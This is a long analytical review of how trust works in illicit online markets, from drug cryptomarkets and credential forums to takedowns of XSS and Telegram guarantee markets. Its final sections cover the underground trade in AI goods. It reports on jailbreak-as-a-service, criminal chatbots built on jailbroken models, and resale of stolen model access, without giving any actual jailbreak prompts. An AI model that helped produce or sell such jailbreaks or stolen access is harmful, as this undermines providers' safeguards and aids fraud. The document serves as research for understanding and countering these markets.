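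Some of the apparent loyalty may have other causes. Norbutas and colleagues did not know where buyers lived, so a buyer may have kept using one vendor because no other posted conveniently to their country. The identifiers also belonged to accounts, and one person can have several accounts. An earlier study of another market found much weaker loyalty, with buyers using 15 vendors on average and making 31 per cent of purchases from their favourite. Norbutas and colleagues think that study understated loyalty because the market partly masked buyers' names, which could make several people look like one.

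Vendors can also become known without selling anything. Klomp (2021), a thesis on communication between traders, describes the areas of cryptomarket forums for vendors' adverts, rumours about sellers and general debate. It cites Norbutas's finding that vendors who were more active in discussions sold more. Norbutas and colleagues add that this held regardless of the vendor's ratings. A cheat can easily post messages, but a long public record of answering questions takes time to build.

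### A forum without escrow or vendor ratings

The psychedelics forum that Bancroft and colleagues observed relied almost entirely on such records. Members considered it more reliable than larger markets that had both escrow and vendor ratings.

Other controls took their place. Newcomers had to write 50 posts in a separate area before they could enter the main forum. Everyone had to encrypt private messages by hand, and administrators banned people who repeatedly failed to. They also vetted vendors, requiring most of a year's trading and many reviews on other sites. A leading vendor could sponsor someone without that record, but had to cover any losses that person caused. Moderators mediated complaints and listed vendors they considered rogue. They banned one vendor's whole team because they could no longer be sure who controlled its accounts.

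Members thought paying vendors in advance was less risky than using escrow. A dishonest vendor can steal only from their own customers, while an operator can take everyone's escrow at once. Members accepted that a vendor might practise "selective scamming", keeping the money for perhaps one order in a hundred and blaming the post or the police. At that rate buyers lose 1 per cent on average, less than the 3 to 6 per cent commission that most cryptomarkets charge, although the loss falls entirely on the few whose orders never arrive.

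The evidence that the forum was reliable consists of members' accounts and its survival. Bancroft and colleagues had no sales figures or count of failed orders, and people who had lost money may have left before the five months of observation began. The forum had no ratings of its own and relied partly on those from other markets. When those markets closed, administrators complained that new vendors could no longer prove themselves. This problem recurs because, as *Reputation transferability across contexts* (Norbutas, Corten and Ruiter, 2020) notes, cryptomarkets rarely operate for longer than a year. A group with strong admission rules can do without escrow, but this case does not show that removing safeguards makes a market more honest.

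### A few vendors make most of the sales

If buyers choose vendors with many ratings and then stay with them, sales should be concentrated among a few vendors. Harinam and Ariel (2024), in *Network Structure and Trust Formation in Cryptomarkets Based on Reputation*, looked for this pattern in 5,434 Abraxas sales by 269 vendors.

| Sales per vendor | Vendors | Share of vendors | Share of all sales |
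|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 138 | 51% | 7% |
| 8 to 49 | 102 | 38% | 32% to 46% |
| 50 or more | 29 | 11% | 46% to 61% |

The shares of sales can only be given as ranges because they are calculated from the researchers' counts, which group the busier vendors into bands. The busiest vendor made 330 sales, while 42 vendors made just one. Income was similarly uneven. Half of the vendors earned less than about $473 over the whole period, and the highest earner made $68,813, or about 12 per cent of the market's revenue.

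Harinam and Ariel attribute the concentration partly to trust, because each sale brings a rating that attracts more buyers. They can't separate this effect from simpler causes with their data, such as better stock or an earlier start. A vendor who joined in the final week, for example, would appear unsuccessful. Their results also don't independently confirm those of Norbutas and colleagues, because both teams used the same copies of Abraxas. Those copies captured, on average, about 92 per cent of the items on sale.

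AlphaBay probably had a similar pattern. Its average listing made 15 sales, with a standard deviation of 73, which can happen only if a few listings sold far more than the rest. The number of vendors on a market is therefore a poor guide to how much they sell. On Abraxas, the 138 smallest vendors made up half of the sellers but made only 7 per cent of the sales.

Two thirds of buyers on Abraxas dealt with only one vendor, but this is weak evidence of loyalty because most of them bought only once. Among the 1,175 buyers who bought at least twice, 30 per cent stayed with one vendor.

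### Most vendors sell one kind of drug

The typical Abraxas vendor sold a single type of drug, such as cannabis or stimulants. On AlphaBay, only half of the vendors kept to one type, according to *An EU-focused analysis of drug supply on the AlphaBay marketplace*, a report by the European Union's drugs agency (EUDA). Half of the drug sellers there also tended to stay within one range of weights, mostly retail amounts. Small vendors may explain part of the difference between the two markets, because they make a market look more specialised than it is. A vendor with one sale can have sold only one type of drug.

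Sales records show what a vendor sells but rarely who produced it. A cannabis vendor may grow the plants or buy them wholesale, and the listing looks the same. A vendor who sells only one product may therefore still do several jobs in the supply chain, unlike the cybercrime specialists described in *Go See a Specialist?* by van Wegberg, Miedema and colleagues.

### Why almost every rating has five stars

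On Abraxas, 96.5 per cent of sales received five stars, as did about 91 per cent on Silk Road 3.1. Many of the buyers were probably satisfied, but several things push ratings upwards.

Vendors with bad ratings tend to leave the market. Harinam and Ariel cite research by Batikas and Kretschmer on the Agora market, where lower-ranked sellers left more often than they cut their prices. Since vendors can easily take a new name, leaving may be easier than repairing a damaged record. Buyers who have been cheated also leave, and some may never post a rating. Others may stay silent because they still need the vendor's help. Holtkamp and colleagues note that a vendor can refuse to refund or resend an order after a negative review.

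Buyers therefore learn little from average scores. A vendor with 98 five-star ratings and two zeros still averages 4.9. The number of bad ratings is more useful but still hard to interpret. Norbutas and colleagues found that other buyers' bad ratings had no clear effect on returning customers when everything below five stars counted as negative, but did put buyers off when four-star ratings were left out. Written comments could help distinguish a mild complaint from an accusation of theft, but about 70 per cent of the ratings on Silk Road 3.1 had no text.

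Researchers disagree about whether vendors can inflate their own reputations. Harinam and Ariel argue that they can't, because as far as anyone can tell vendors cannot alter what buyers post. Moeller points out that sellers can open false accounts and post the praise themselves. Moeller's view is more convincing, because faking a purchase costs so little. A vendor who buys a $20 item from their own shop 50 times gets the money back apart from the 3 to 6 per cent commission, a total of $30 to $60. On Abraxas, those 50 sales would have put the vendor among the top 29.

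None of these studies estimates what share of ratings is fake. If many are, the markets were less concentrated than they look, and the price studies understate what a genuine reputation is worth. Moeller adds that a seller with an honest record can still cheat later, which is why an exit scam can succeed even when a market's ratings are accurate.

### Which AI goods resemble drugs

Digital goods made up only 6 per cent of sales on Abraxas, and Norbutas and colleagues excluded them because they do not need to be shipped. Whether the findings apply to AI goods therefore depends on which features of the drug trade produced those findings.

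AI goods involve no physical delivery. A drug parcel takes days to arrive, so escrow can cover the wait, and the buyer can report whether the parcel came. A login arrives in minutes, and the buyer may give it five stars long before it fails. Ratings for AI goods should therefore be at least as favourable as those for drugs, but less informative. Escrow probably matters less too. If the AlphaBay pattern holds, someone buying a $100 subscription would care little about escrow, while someone buying several thousand dollars' worth of stolen quota might insist on it.

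Dishonest drug vendors who deliver by post can also claim that customs officers seized a missing parcel. Sellers of stolen access and relay services can similarly blame the provider when an account stops working, and the customer can't tell whether the provider banned it or the seller sold it to too many people.

Repeat buying in drug markets is a better guide to this trade, but only for some of the goods. Drug users use up what they buy and need more. Customers of wrapper and relay services also have to pay again when their subscription or allowance runs out, so these services should have loyal customers and a few dominant sellers. Single stolen accounts fail often enough to create repeat demand, though a buyer whose account has just stopped working may not return to the same seller. Someone who bought a jailbreak prompt needs another only when the provider blocks it, and someone who bought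 a model file can keep using it indefinitely.

Drug users can also judge much of what they bought by taking it, even if they can't tell exactly what it contains. Jailbreaks and model files are at least as easy to test, since the buyer can see whether the model still refuses. Wrapper and relay services are harder to judge because a customer may not notice that the seller has substituted another model. Like the buyer of a diluted drug, that customer may return every month and leave sincere five-star ratings. A newcomer could learn from those ratings that the service works, but not which model it uses.

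## Forum archives, seized records and closures in credential markets

Stolen logins are a closer precedent for stolen model access than drugs are. Like a stolen bank or film-streaming login, a stolen chatbot login can be delivered at once and sold to several people, but it can stop working at any time.

Sellers of logins often advertise in public forum threads and make deals in private messages, so copies of the public pages show few completed sales. Researchers have learned more from databases that hackers leaked and from one forum that records its members' deals. Police closures also show what traders do when the people they relied on suddenly disappear.

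### From theft to sale

Someone who uses a stolen login may not have stolen it. Some criminals infect computers with programs that copy saved passwords and cookies. Others test which logins still work, sort them by service or country, and resell them. On darknet markets between 2011 and 2017, criminals could buy a tool or service for most steps of the common schemes, although the choice was often narrow. Vendors there also sold goods such as hacked Netflix and Spotify accounts directly to consumers. These retail sales totaled about $7 million over the period.

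Each handover takes time, and logins keep failing in the meantime. If owners and companies cancelled 5 per cent of the remaining stolen logins each day, about 40 per cent of a batch that took ten days to get from the thief to the final buyers would be useless on arrival, even if everyone in the chain were honest. A recent check is therefore worth paying for, although a login that passes may still fail the next day.

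Genesis Market partly solved this problem by selling profiles of infected computers and updating each profile while the computer stayed infected. A profile combined passwords with cookies and details of the victim's browser. Customers paid for continued supply as well as for a file, much as customers of a relay service do.

### Written rules and enforced rules

Allodi and colleagues compared two forums that both had written rules, ranks and reputation points. The forums differed mainly in whether administrators applied the rules.

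The German forum Carders.de reserved its upper trading area for members with at least 150 posts and four months' membership. Allodi and colleagues studied the forum's leaked database, which covers a year of activity, and found that most traders in that area had entered before their 150th post, many of them soon after registering. The ordinary market required only five posts, yet more than half of its traders got in sooner. The forum's software could have enforced both rules automatically. Members of the upper area had lower reputation scores than members of the ordinary market. Administrators banned 205 of the 2,908 market users for cheating and 148 for holding second accounts, but the forum had no system for settling disputes or compensating victims.

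The Russian-language forum, which the researchers call HackMarket.ru to conceal its identity, limited how far members could manipulate reputations. Only members with more than 30 posts could award reputation points, and nobody could give another member more than five in a day. A buyer who complained had to supply evidence, such as chat logs or a record of the transfer, and the accused seller lost automatically if they didn't reply within seven days. In a dispute over $390, the seller never replied and the administrator banned the account. In another, over $1,400, the seller went unpunished after showing that the buyer's payment had never been collected. Administrators also looked for evidence outside the forum, and one told a buyer to ask the money-transfer company who had received the payment.

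Allodi and colleagues argue that accused sellers would not have defended themselves unless they valued their names. This is plausible, because returning under a new name was slow and difficult. But the researchers describe only three trials in detail, and the forums also differed in language and in what their members mainly sold. Enforcement may therefore explain only part of the contrast.

These trials also dealt with fairly simple questions. The arbitrator had to decide whether the buyer had paid and whether the goods had arrived, and payments and deliveries both leave records. If a customer complained that a relay service was answering with a cheaper model, chat logs and payment records would not show whether the complaint was true. The arbitrator would have to test the service, and the seller could switch back to the promised model during the test.

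Campobasso and colleagues compared the safeguards of 23 underground markets and counted a market as successful if activity there had led to the arrest of at least one seller. An arrest is good evidence of real trade, but arrests also depend on which markets the police choose to investigate.

Careful vetting also failed to prevent distrust among members of Darkode, an invitation-only forum for English-speaking hackers that the FBI dismantled in July 2015. In *Darkode*, Dupont, Côté and colleagues (2017) used a leaked database of 4,788 discussion threads to study how 344 applicants introduced themselves to the members deciding whether to admit them. An applicant's history can show skill and connections, but it can't show how that person will behave when cheating becomes profitable. The leak also shows that restricted entry did not keep the forum's discussions secret.

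### Contracts on Hack Forums

In June 2018, Hack Forums, a large English-language forum, introduced a system for recording deals. One member proposes a contract, and the other has 72 hours to accept it. When both have done their part, they mark it complete and rate each other. Either member can open a dispute instead. The forum made contracts compulsory for all deals from March 2019 and threatened to close the accounts of anyone who avoided them.

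*Turning Up the Dial*, by Vu, Hughes and colleagues, analyses the 188,236 contracts that members created in the system's first two years. The percentages for each type in the table are calculated from their counts.

| Type of contract | Created | Completed | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | 122,134 | 33% | 0.8% |
| Exchange, mostly of currencies | 40,368 | 70% | 1.1% |
| Purchase | 22,403 | 53% | 2.8% |
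| Trade | 2,350 | 56% | 0.9% |
| Vouch copy | 981 | 58% | 0.3% |
| All | 188,236 | 43% | 1.1% |

Only a third of the sale contracts were recorded as completed. Some traders may have finished deals without recording them, but counting every sale contract as a sale could overstate the number of sales about threefold. These contracts were closer to a purchase than an advert is, because each named a particular buyer and seller.

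The low dispute rate does not prove that members were honest, because opening a dispute makes the details of a contract public, which may deter someone who has bought stolen goods. Disputes reached 2 to 3 per cent of contracts in the months before the system became compulsory, then fell to about 1 per cent. The fall need not mean that trust improved. Members created 2.7 times as many contracts in the first compulsory month as in the month before, which would produce a fall of about this size if the number of disputes stayed the same.

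Stated prices were also unreliable. Vu and colleagues manually checked 163 contracts valued above $1,000, comparing some with public cryptocurrency records. They confirmed the stated value in half of them and found a different value, usually lower, in another 43 per cent. One seller advertised a service for $1,000 and received $200.

Most members traded very little. About 5 per cent of users accounted for more than 70 per cent of contracts. The typical user who accepted a first contract in the year after the system became compulsory was active in it for less than a day. Only 122 of these newcomers, about 2 per cent, became much busier, with a median of 49 accepted contracts. Most of the 122 had built their reputations through exchanges, usually of currencies, such as PayPal money for bitcoin.

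Bad ratings seemed to hurt newcomers more than established users. First-time users with more negative ratings completed fewer contracts, while established users with more negative ratings completed more. Vu and colleagues conclude that members judge newcomers more strictly. But busy traders have more chances to get a bad rating, and adjusting for their number of contracts may not fully remove this effect.

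Few of these deals were for logins. Accounts and licences appeared in 1,286 of the 12,703 completed public contracts that the researchers could classify, and these were worth about $22,000 in total, or roughly $17 each. Some were probably lawful software licences. The details of 84 per cent of completed contracts were private. The study is therefore stronger evidence of how a forum builds trust than of how reliably its members sell stolen accounts. It also suggests that sellers of AI access could exploit this trust, because a long record of small, honest currency exchanges would help someone sell chatbot subscriptions but would not show whether they can supply the promised model.

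### When police run the market

A closure removes a market on a date its traders did not choose, so researchers can treat it as a natural experiment and compare trade before and after. The comparison is imperfect because police choose which markets to close, and other things may change at the same time.

In June 2017, as part of Operation Bayonet, Dutch police secretly took control of Hansa, a darknet market. When an American-led operation took AlphaBay offline in early July, many of its users moved to Hansa, where the Dutch police were recording orders and messages. The police closed Hansa on 20 July, and much of the remaining trade went to Dream Market, which stayed open until 2019. The operation gave people a lasting reason to suspect any market that survives a police raid.

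The operation that seized Genesis Market in April 2023 also targeted its customers, and police in several countries arrested or questioned people who had used the site. A buyer might accept the risk of losing $20 to a dishonest seller, but a market's purchase records can expose every customer to the police, including those whose sellers were honest.

### The arrest of the alleged XSS administrator

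XSS was a Russian-language forum with more than 50,000 members, who traded malware, stolen data and access to company networks. *Understanding Illicit Ecosystems*, by the security company Flashpoint, describes the forum's "People's Court" section for complaints and arbitration. On 22 July 2025, police in Kyiv arrested a 38-year-old man on suspicion of running the forum. Europol, the European Union's police agency, said he had arbitrated disputes between criminals and guaranteed their transactions. It estimated he had made €7 million from advertising and fees (The Hacker News, 2025).

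The arrest removed the person who settled disputes and left members unsure who controlled the forum. XSS soon reappeared at a new address. Its new administrator dismissed the old moderators, members' balances dropped to zero, and the site asked members for another deposit, according to the cybercrime news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025). The former moderators opened a rival forum, DamageLib, and said that police had seized XSS. Many members suspected that police were running the relaunched site, as they had once run Hansa.

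KELA's *XSS Forum After Takedown* (2025), an analysis by a company that monitors such forums, covers the first five weeks after the takedown. DamageLib attracted 33,487 users, about two thirds as many as XSS had, but they posted only 3,107 public messages in its first month, compared with more than 14,400 on XSS in the month before the raid. Many people had apparently registered to watch or to protect their names, not to trade. Visits to Exploit, an older rival, rose by 24 per cent over the month, but they peaked two days after the arrest and then began returning to normal. The traffic figures exclude visits through Tor, which many members may have preferred after the raid.

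The relaunched XSS could not repay its members' deposits in full. Members estimated that the forum owed 50 to 55 bitcoin, about $6 million, and the administrator put withdrawal requests at about $843,000. In a poll on how to share out the money, the most popular option was to pay everyone the same percentage. The administrator reported sending these payments on 28 August, and some members confirmed receiving them. Deposits, which are meant to protect buyers from dishonest sellers, had exposed sellers to the forum's failure. Members of the psychedelics forum had rejected central escrow for much the same reason.

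KELA found that the marketplace section of the relaunched XSS stayed active, but members complained that the adverts came from newly registered, unverified accounts and that scammers had taken over the section. Few well-known members were still posting. This resembles a lemons market, in which reliable sellers leave while adverts continue. Someone counting only adverts could have wrongly concluded that the forum had recovered.

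Established traders also struggled to take their reputations to a new forum. DamageLib first asked people not to use their old names, so that police could not trace them. It later reserved those names to prevent impersonation and let members reclaim them after a check. The moderators also had to prove their identities, and a moderator on Exploit vouched for them. A reputation could therefore survive the closure of one forum if people on another could confirm it, but proving a link to an old account also helped anyone trying to identify its owner.

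Members had reason to worry about this, because they believed the police had copied private messages and the logs of a chat service linked to the forum. KrebsOnSecurity quotes one who wrote that "the myth of the 'trusted person' is shattered". Flashpoint later described a community split between several sites. DamageLib had given up trade, and a former moderator had opened another forum, Rehub, for buying and selling. The arrest raised traffic to a rival for a few weeks but damaged trust for longer.

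That damage may not be permanent. XSS began as a forum whose administrator was arrested in 2017. The forum relaunched as XSS the following year from a partial backup and became one of the leading forums in the Russian-speaking underground.

### Telegram guarantee markets

Intel 471's *After disruption, XSS cybercrime forum faces loss of trust* (2025) notes that forums remain in use alongside messaging apps, and that the most popular forums offer escrow and ratings. Chinese-language *guarantee markets* offer similar protection on Telegram. Each market consists of many chat groups run by separate merchants, who leave deposits with the operator, who can use them to compensate cheated customers.

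The largest guarantee marketplace was Huione Guarantee, which handled at least $31 billion after it opened in 2021. AlphaBay handled about $1 billion, according to *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a RUSI article by Tom Robinson of the cryptocurrency-tracing company Elliptic. Merchants on these marketplaces sell stolen data, fake investment sites and other supplies to online fraudsters, and some sell AI tools for making deepfakes. Much of the money passing through is being laundered, so the totals greatly exceed the value of the data and tools sold.

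Telegram banned thousands of Huione's channels in May 2025, and the market closed. Its merchants could move to a rival, Tudou Guarantee. The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026) reported that Huione had bought 30 per cent of it in December 2024. Elliptic found that within about six weeks Tudou was receiving as much money as Huione had before the ban, according to CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*.

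Another tracing company, TRM Labs, disagrees about where the trade went. Its *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume* says Tudou's activity fell by more than 70 per cent after Telegram's crackdown, while inflows to a third market, Xinbi Guarantee, nearly doubled. The companies may have measured different periods or linked different cryptocurrency wallets to each market. They agree that the ban ended Huione's business and that trade on Telegram continued. By January 2026, Elliptic estimated that Tudou and Xinbi together were handling almost $2 billion a month, more than these markets had ever handled, according to Schneier on Security's *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market* (2026).

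Tudou closed early in 2026 under pressure from Chinese police. Robinson later estimated Xinbi's trade at $35 million a day, or a little over $1 billion a month. That is about half of what the two markets had handled together in January, so some of Tudou's customers either did not move to Xinbi or traded less there. Robinson counts dozens of similar markets that could have taken the rest of the trade.

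Merchants can move easily between markets because customers rely on the deposit more than on the merchant's name. Recorded Future's *Inside Tajin Group’s Phishing and Money Laundering Network* (2026) profiles a vendor that sold phishing and money-laundering services on two of these markets. According to IntelFusions' *Fraud vendor buys 100 Telegram names to stay untraceable* (2026), the group worked on Dabai from May 2025 until April 2026 and then moved to Xinbi. It also bought and sold at least 100 Telegram usernames. Such a vendor can replace its names cheaply, but a new deposit is expensive, which makes it the kind of entry cost that Friedman and Resnick recommend. Adding up the vendors seen on each market over a year would count this group twice.

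Telegram's tolerance also helped these markets survive. It had banned Xinbi's channels along with Huione's, but Xinbi opened new ones. Robinson reports that when Telegram was asked why it had not closed these, it said it no longer prohibited guarantee markets because they helped Chinese users avoid controls on moving money abroad. Huione's merchants could post a deposit with another operator on the same app, but XSS's members had no such alternative. They depended on one administrator and on records that the police might now hold.

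In September 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on Xinbi and obtained a warrant to seize its Telegram channels. Reddick (2026), in *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*, reported on the day of the announcement that the main channel had disappeared and that the government had taken $52.8 million from 52 linked wallets. The sum equalled about a day and a half of business at Xinbi's earlier rate of trade. The loss could matter more if the wallets held merchants' deposits, because Xinbi would then have less money to compensate cheated customers.

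## Adverts and forum discussion of AI goods

Researchers studying cryptomarkets could use dated ratings as a proxy for drug sales. For AI goods, they mostly have adverts and forum threads in which people ask for, review and complain about the goods. Complaints can reveal more than adverts because people who complain have often tried the product.

The largest study of these threads found that interest in criminal chatbots had faded by the end of 2025, but several security companies reported rapid growth early in 2026. Much of the disagreement arises because they counted different things.

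### A search through 100 million posts

Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept the whole thread if any post matched. After removing threads that began before November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, they had 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025. Many of these probably had little to do with AI, since a passing mention of a phone model would be enough to include a long thread.

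The researchers then ran a topic model, a program that groups texts with similar meanings. It produced 122 topics of at least ten threads each, and 11 concerned AI. One covered the resale of OpenAI credit, and another WormGPT and jailbreaks. The AI topics never contained more than 100 threads in a month.

That figure is too low, because the program assigns no topic to a thread if it finds too few similar ones. The researchers checked six AI boards on one site and found that the program had left out 43.7 per cent of the threads. If it missed the same share everywhere, a month with 100 grouped threads had about 178 in total. This correction is rough, because it comes from a single site and threads about new kinds of product are especially likely to be left out.

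Two researchers also read 3,203 threads. They chose 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics. A language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about writing code with AI, though about a fifth of these were irrelevant. So four fifths of the threads were selected for a subject other than the trade in AI goods. One of the researchers partly made up for this by reading more than 20,000 further discussions.

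### Criminal chatbots disappointed their users

Until late 2024, developers advertised new criminal chatbots on most of the major forums. Members responded mainly by asking for free access or speculating about the future of hacking. Those who had tried the chatbots often said they were not very useful, and Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that the chatbots had helped beginners write working tools. Discussion of these products declined from early 2024, as members turned to jailbreaking mainstream models.

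In the second quarter of 2024, people who said they had developed a well-known criminal chatbot wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". The researchers who quoted the post reworded it slightly to protect the writer. The developers said the chatbot ran on GPT-J 6B, a freely available model, and that anyone could get equal or better results by using a well-known jailbreak on ChatGPT itself. If this is true, customers paid for something they could have had for free. Escrow would not have helped them, because the seller had delivered a chatbot that answered forbidden questions, as promised.

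A fall in discussion can also mean that people have learned to use a product and no longer need advice. Hughes and his co-authors explain a similar fall in threads about AI-written articles this way, but they reject the explanation for criminal chatbots because threads about the chatbots contained complaints instead of successes. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) favours it for criminal AI in general, arguing that more criminals now run models on their own computers and have less reason to visit forums. The forum evidence cannot rule this out, since people who use a model privately may never write about it.

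### Most public jailbreaks last only days

By late 2024, forum members were complaining that jailbreaks for commercial models had become hard to find and usually worked for a week or less. The methods they discussed in 2026 were more elaborate. Some members shared jailbreaks for downloadable models instead. These jailbreaks keep working because nobody updates the user's copy, but members found these models slower and less capable.

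A prompt that lasts a week on average fails far too soon to support a seller's reputation. If it is equally likely to fail on any day, it has about a 1 per cent chance of lasting a month, far below the 44 per cent that kept the patient seller honest in the earlier example. A seller who can keep finding new prompts can still offer a subscription. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, by Ciancaglini and Sancho of the security company Trend Micro, describes this kind of service. It reports that "jailbreak-as-a-service" dominated the market at the end of 2025, with a few established sellers replacing the earlier stream of short-lived brands.

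The one-week figure comes from members' remarks, not timed tests. It probably understates how long private jailbreaks last, because providers can also read public forums, and anyone with a durable method has a reason to keep it secret.

### Fake Claude access and automated reputations

Hughes and colleagues later extended their sample to 10 July 2026 and read 575 more threads. Both they and forum members noticed a marked increase in scams, mostly by people pretending to resell access to Anthropic's Claude or upgrades to its "Max" subscription. Many members were adopting Claude for ordinary programming at the time, so newcomers looking for a discount may have attracted scammers. Without counts of scams or honest sales, it is impossible to tell whether buying access became riskier or just more common.

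AI has also made it easier to look trustworthy. Frequent posting can bring a member privileges or customers, as it did on HackMarket.ru and the drug markets. The researchers found members using language models to write posts in bulk, often long bulleted explanations of basic security concepts. A record of helpful answers, which used to take months to build, is therefore weaker evidence about the member who posted them. Many of the AI-written posts were easy to recognise, and other members complained about them, but posts that passed as human would not have drawn these complaints. The researchers did not link any of the posts to a particular fraud.

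### What public forums leave out

This study covers forums that anyone can join, so it provides little evidence about invitation-only groups or private messages. Members who have found a profitable use for AI may also prefer not to advertise it. Hughes and colleagues reply that a useful new tool would normally lead to guides, add-ons and paid help on public forums, and they found few of these. This argument is persuasive for software that many people want help with, but weaker for stolen access, because a relay service with enough regular customers doesn't need to start a thread.

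Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, included forums that vet their members. They searched the collection of Flare, a company that monitors criminal sites, for discussion of AI and its malicious uses between January and July 2025. The search returned 12,707 threads, and they kept 163 from 21 forums after checking summaries and applying exclusion rules, one of which removed threads about AI pornography.

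Fifty of the 163 threads involved selling, requesting or reviewing criminal AI products, according to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*. Many of these products were wrapper services, and forum members argued about their quality. Buyers also worried that operators were logging their requests or intercepting the stolen data they entered. Neither escrow nor a free trial would reveal this, because an operator can log requests or intercept data even if the wrapper answers every question perfectly.

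In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI was mentioned in nine fraud and hacking communities on Dread, a large darknet forum. Of the 373,024 posts and comments they collected from between 2018 and January 2026, 1,102 (0.30 per cent) used at least one of 32 AI-related expressions. The names of criminal chatbots appeared 109 times. Although rare overall, mentions of AI rose about twentyfold, from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release to 29 a month afterwards. The team left out the communities that markets use for customer support, where users may have discussed purchases more.

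### What sellers charge

Security companies have published more adverts than the academic teams, and these adverts show a range of asking prices. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reported on a conference where Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, presented its findings. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) reproduces adverts from forums and Telegram, and HEAL Security lists the prices of a recent service using the WormGPT name.

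| Good | Advertised price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen ChatGPT account | From $0.10 | Muncaster |
| Stolen Claude session cookie, price offered by a bulk buyer | $0.50 to $35 | Trellix |
| Relay service | 65 per cent below the official price | Trellix |
| Uncensored chatbot | 50 free queries, then from $8 a month | Trellix |
| WormGPT 4 | $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for life | HEAL Security |
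| AI tool for hackers and card fraudsters | $100 a month | Trellix |
| Xanthorox, a chatbot with a separate coding tool | $300 a month | Ciancaglini and Sancho |

These are asking prices, and Rapid7 warns that they change quickly as services close, change names or turn out to be frauds. Rapid7 also mentions packs of jailbreak prompts, but none of the sources gives a price for them. On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, members mostly requested and shared jailbreaks, which fits the prediction that plain text would be hard to sell.

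Prices for stolen Claude logins depend on the type of subscription and how much of its allowance is left. For the most expensive type, the buyer pays $35 if no more than half the allowance seems to have been used, and $5 if it has nearly run out. One would expect this pricing if buyers can check the allowance themselves.

WormGPT 4's lifetime price of $220 is a worse sign for customers. A monthly subscriber would pay more than that by the fifth month. A seller who expected subscribers to stay for years would lose money by charging so little, so this one may expect the service or its customers to disappear sooner, or may just need cash. Once customers have paid for life, the seller also has no repeat business from them to protect.

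Free queries solve part of the trust problem, because a buyer can see that the chatbot answers forbidden questions without paying or arranging escrow.

### Escrow and vouches in the adverts

The bulk buyer of Claude cookies wrote in an advert on the forum Exploit that a guarantor, or escrow agent, was welcome. This is the clearest sign of escrow in any of the adverts, but it shows only that the buyer was willing to use it. Trellix goes further and describes the trade as having "implicit escrow through reputation systems", but these systems are not escrow because they don't involve anyone holding the payment.

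Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes other safeguards. Two newly registered sellers, one offering API keys and the other access to several models, quickly attracted endorsements from other members. Sophos had not tested either service, so the endorsements may have been honest or fake. The developer of the $100-a-month tool in the table had a longer record, with positive feedback and a history of making websites and control panels. Members had also taken complaints about this developer to arbitration, and all appeared to have been resolved. As with the currency traders on Hack Forums, a reputation earned in one business was helping to sell a different product.

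WormGPT listings have had less support. SOCRadar found them in forum sections for unverified sellers and describes threads that dismissed the early criminal chatbots as cash grabs. Halcyon found that some sellers using the WormGPT name take payment and provide nothing, according to CSO Online (2026).

Neither Trellix nor Sophos describes a deposit or a replacement warranty for any of the AI goods. Both companies chose their examples to illustrate a threat, so the omission is weak evidence that sellers do not offer these protections. Neither company counted how many adverts offer escrow, so there is no figure to compare with the 80 per cent for AlphaBay.

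### Why posts multiply faster than sellers

Halcyon examined 77 Telegram channels, 20 darknet forums and five markets, and found 38 posts mentioning AI tools in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026. In Thrive's *The AI Copycat Economy*, an analyst presents almost identical figures as their own count of darknet forum posts about AI hacking tools. The two descriptions differ on whether the count includes Telegram. Halcyon's categories also cover deepfakes and malware, but most of what it found on sale was stolen and jailbroken AI services.

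Flashpoint reported more than 22 million posts discussing or advertising AI for criminal purposes in the first half of 2026. The table compares this count with academic ones. Figures that cover more than a month are shown as monthly averages.

| Source | What was counted | Where | Number per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dupont and colleagues | Threads judged relevant | 21 forums, 2025 | 23 |
| Sundriyal and colleagues | Posts and comments containing an AI term | Nine Dread communities, after ChatGPT's release | 29 |
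| Hughes and colleagues | Threads grouped under AI topics | Cybercrime forums and chat channels, to December 2025 | Never above 100 |
| Halcyon, reported by Muncaster | Posts mentioning AI tools | Telegram, forums and markets, February 2026 | 1,486 |
| Flashpoint | Posts about AI and crime | Forums, Telegram and public sites such as Reddit, 2026 | About 3.7 million |

Part of the range is due to Telegram, where sellers can use bots to repeat the same advert at almost no cost. In November 2025, Flare collected more than 240 million Telegram messages, compared with 4.5 million posts from forums and markets (about 150,000 a day). One seller who posted daily in 50 Telegram channels would produce 1,400 posts in February, nearly enough to account for the whole increase that Halcyon found. Cynthia Kaiser, who presented Halcyon's figures, said that sellers deliberately use several channels so that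 the others survive if one closes.

A seller can also advertise several brands. Trend Micro's *Surging Hype* describes a single post offering four criminal chatbots, which disappeared after a week. Several brands may also share a model. Lin and colleagues traced 212 criminal AI services to eight backends. A bad product can even get more mentions because it is bad, since a warning that WormGPT is a scam contains the same keyword as an advert for it.

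Some of the growth in 2026 is probably real. The extended sample that Hughes and colleagues collected covered only seven more months than the original but contained 77,395 more threads, or about 11,000 a month, compared with 2,600 before. These are loose keyword matches, and the archive may have added forums or older threads, but they suggest that AI came up much more often. The figure of 100 threads a month therefore should not be applied to 2026. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes criminals' adoption of AI in those two months as widespread but uneven, which fits a general increase better than a sudden rush into one market.

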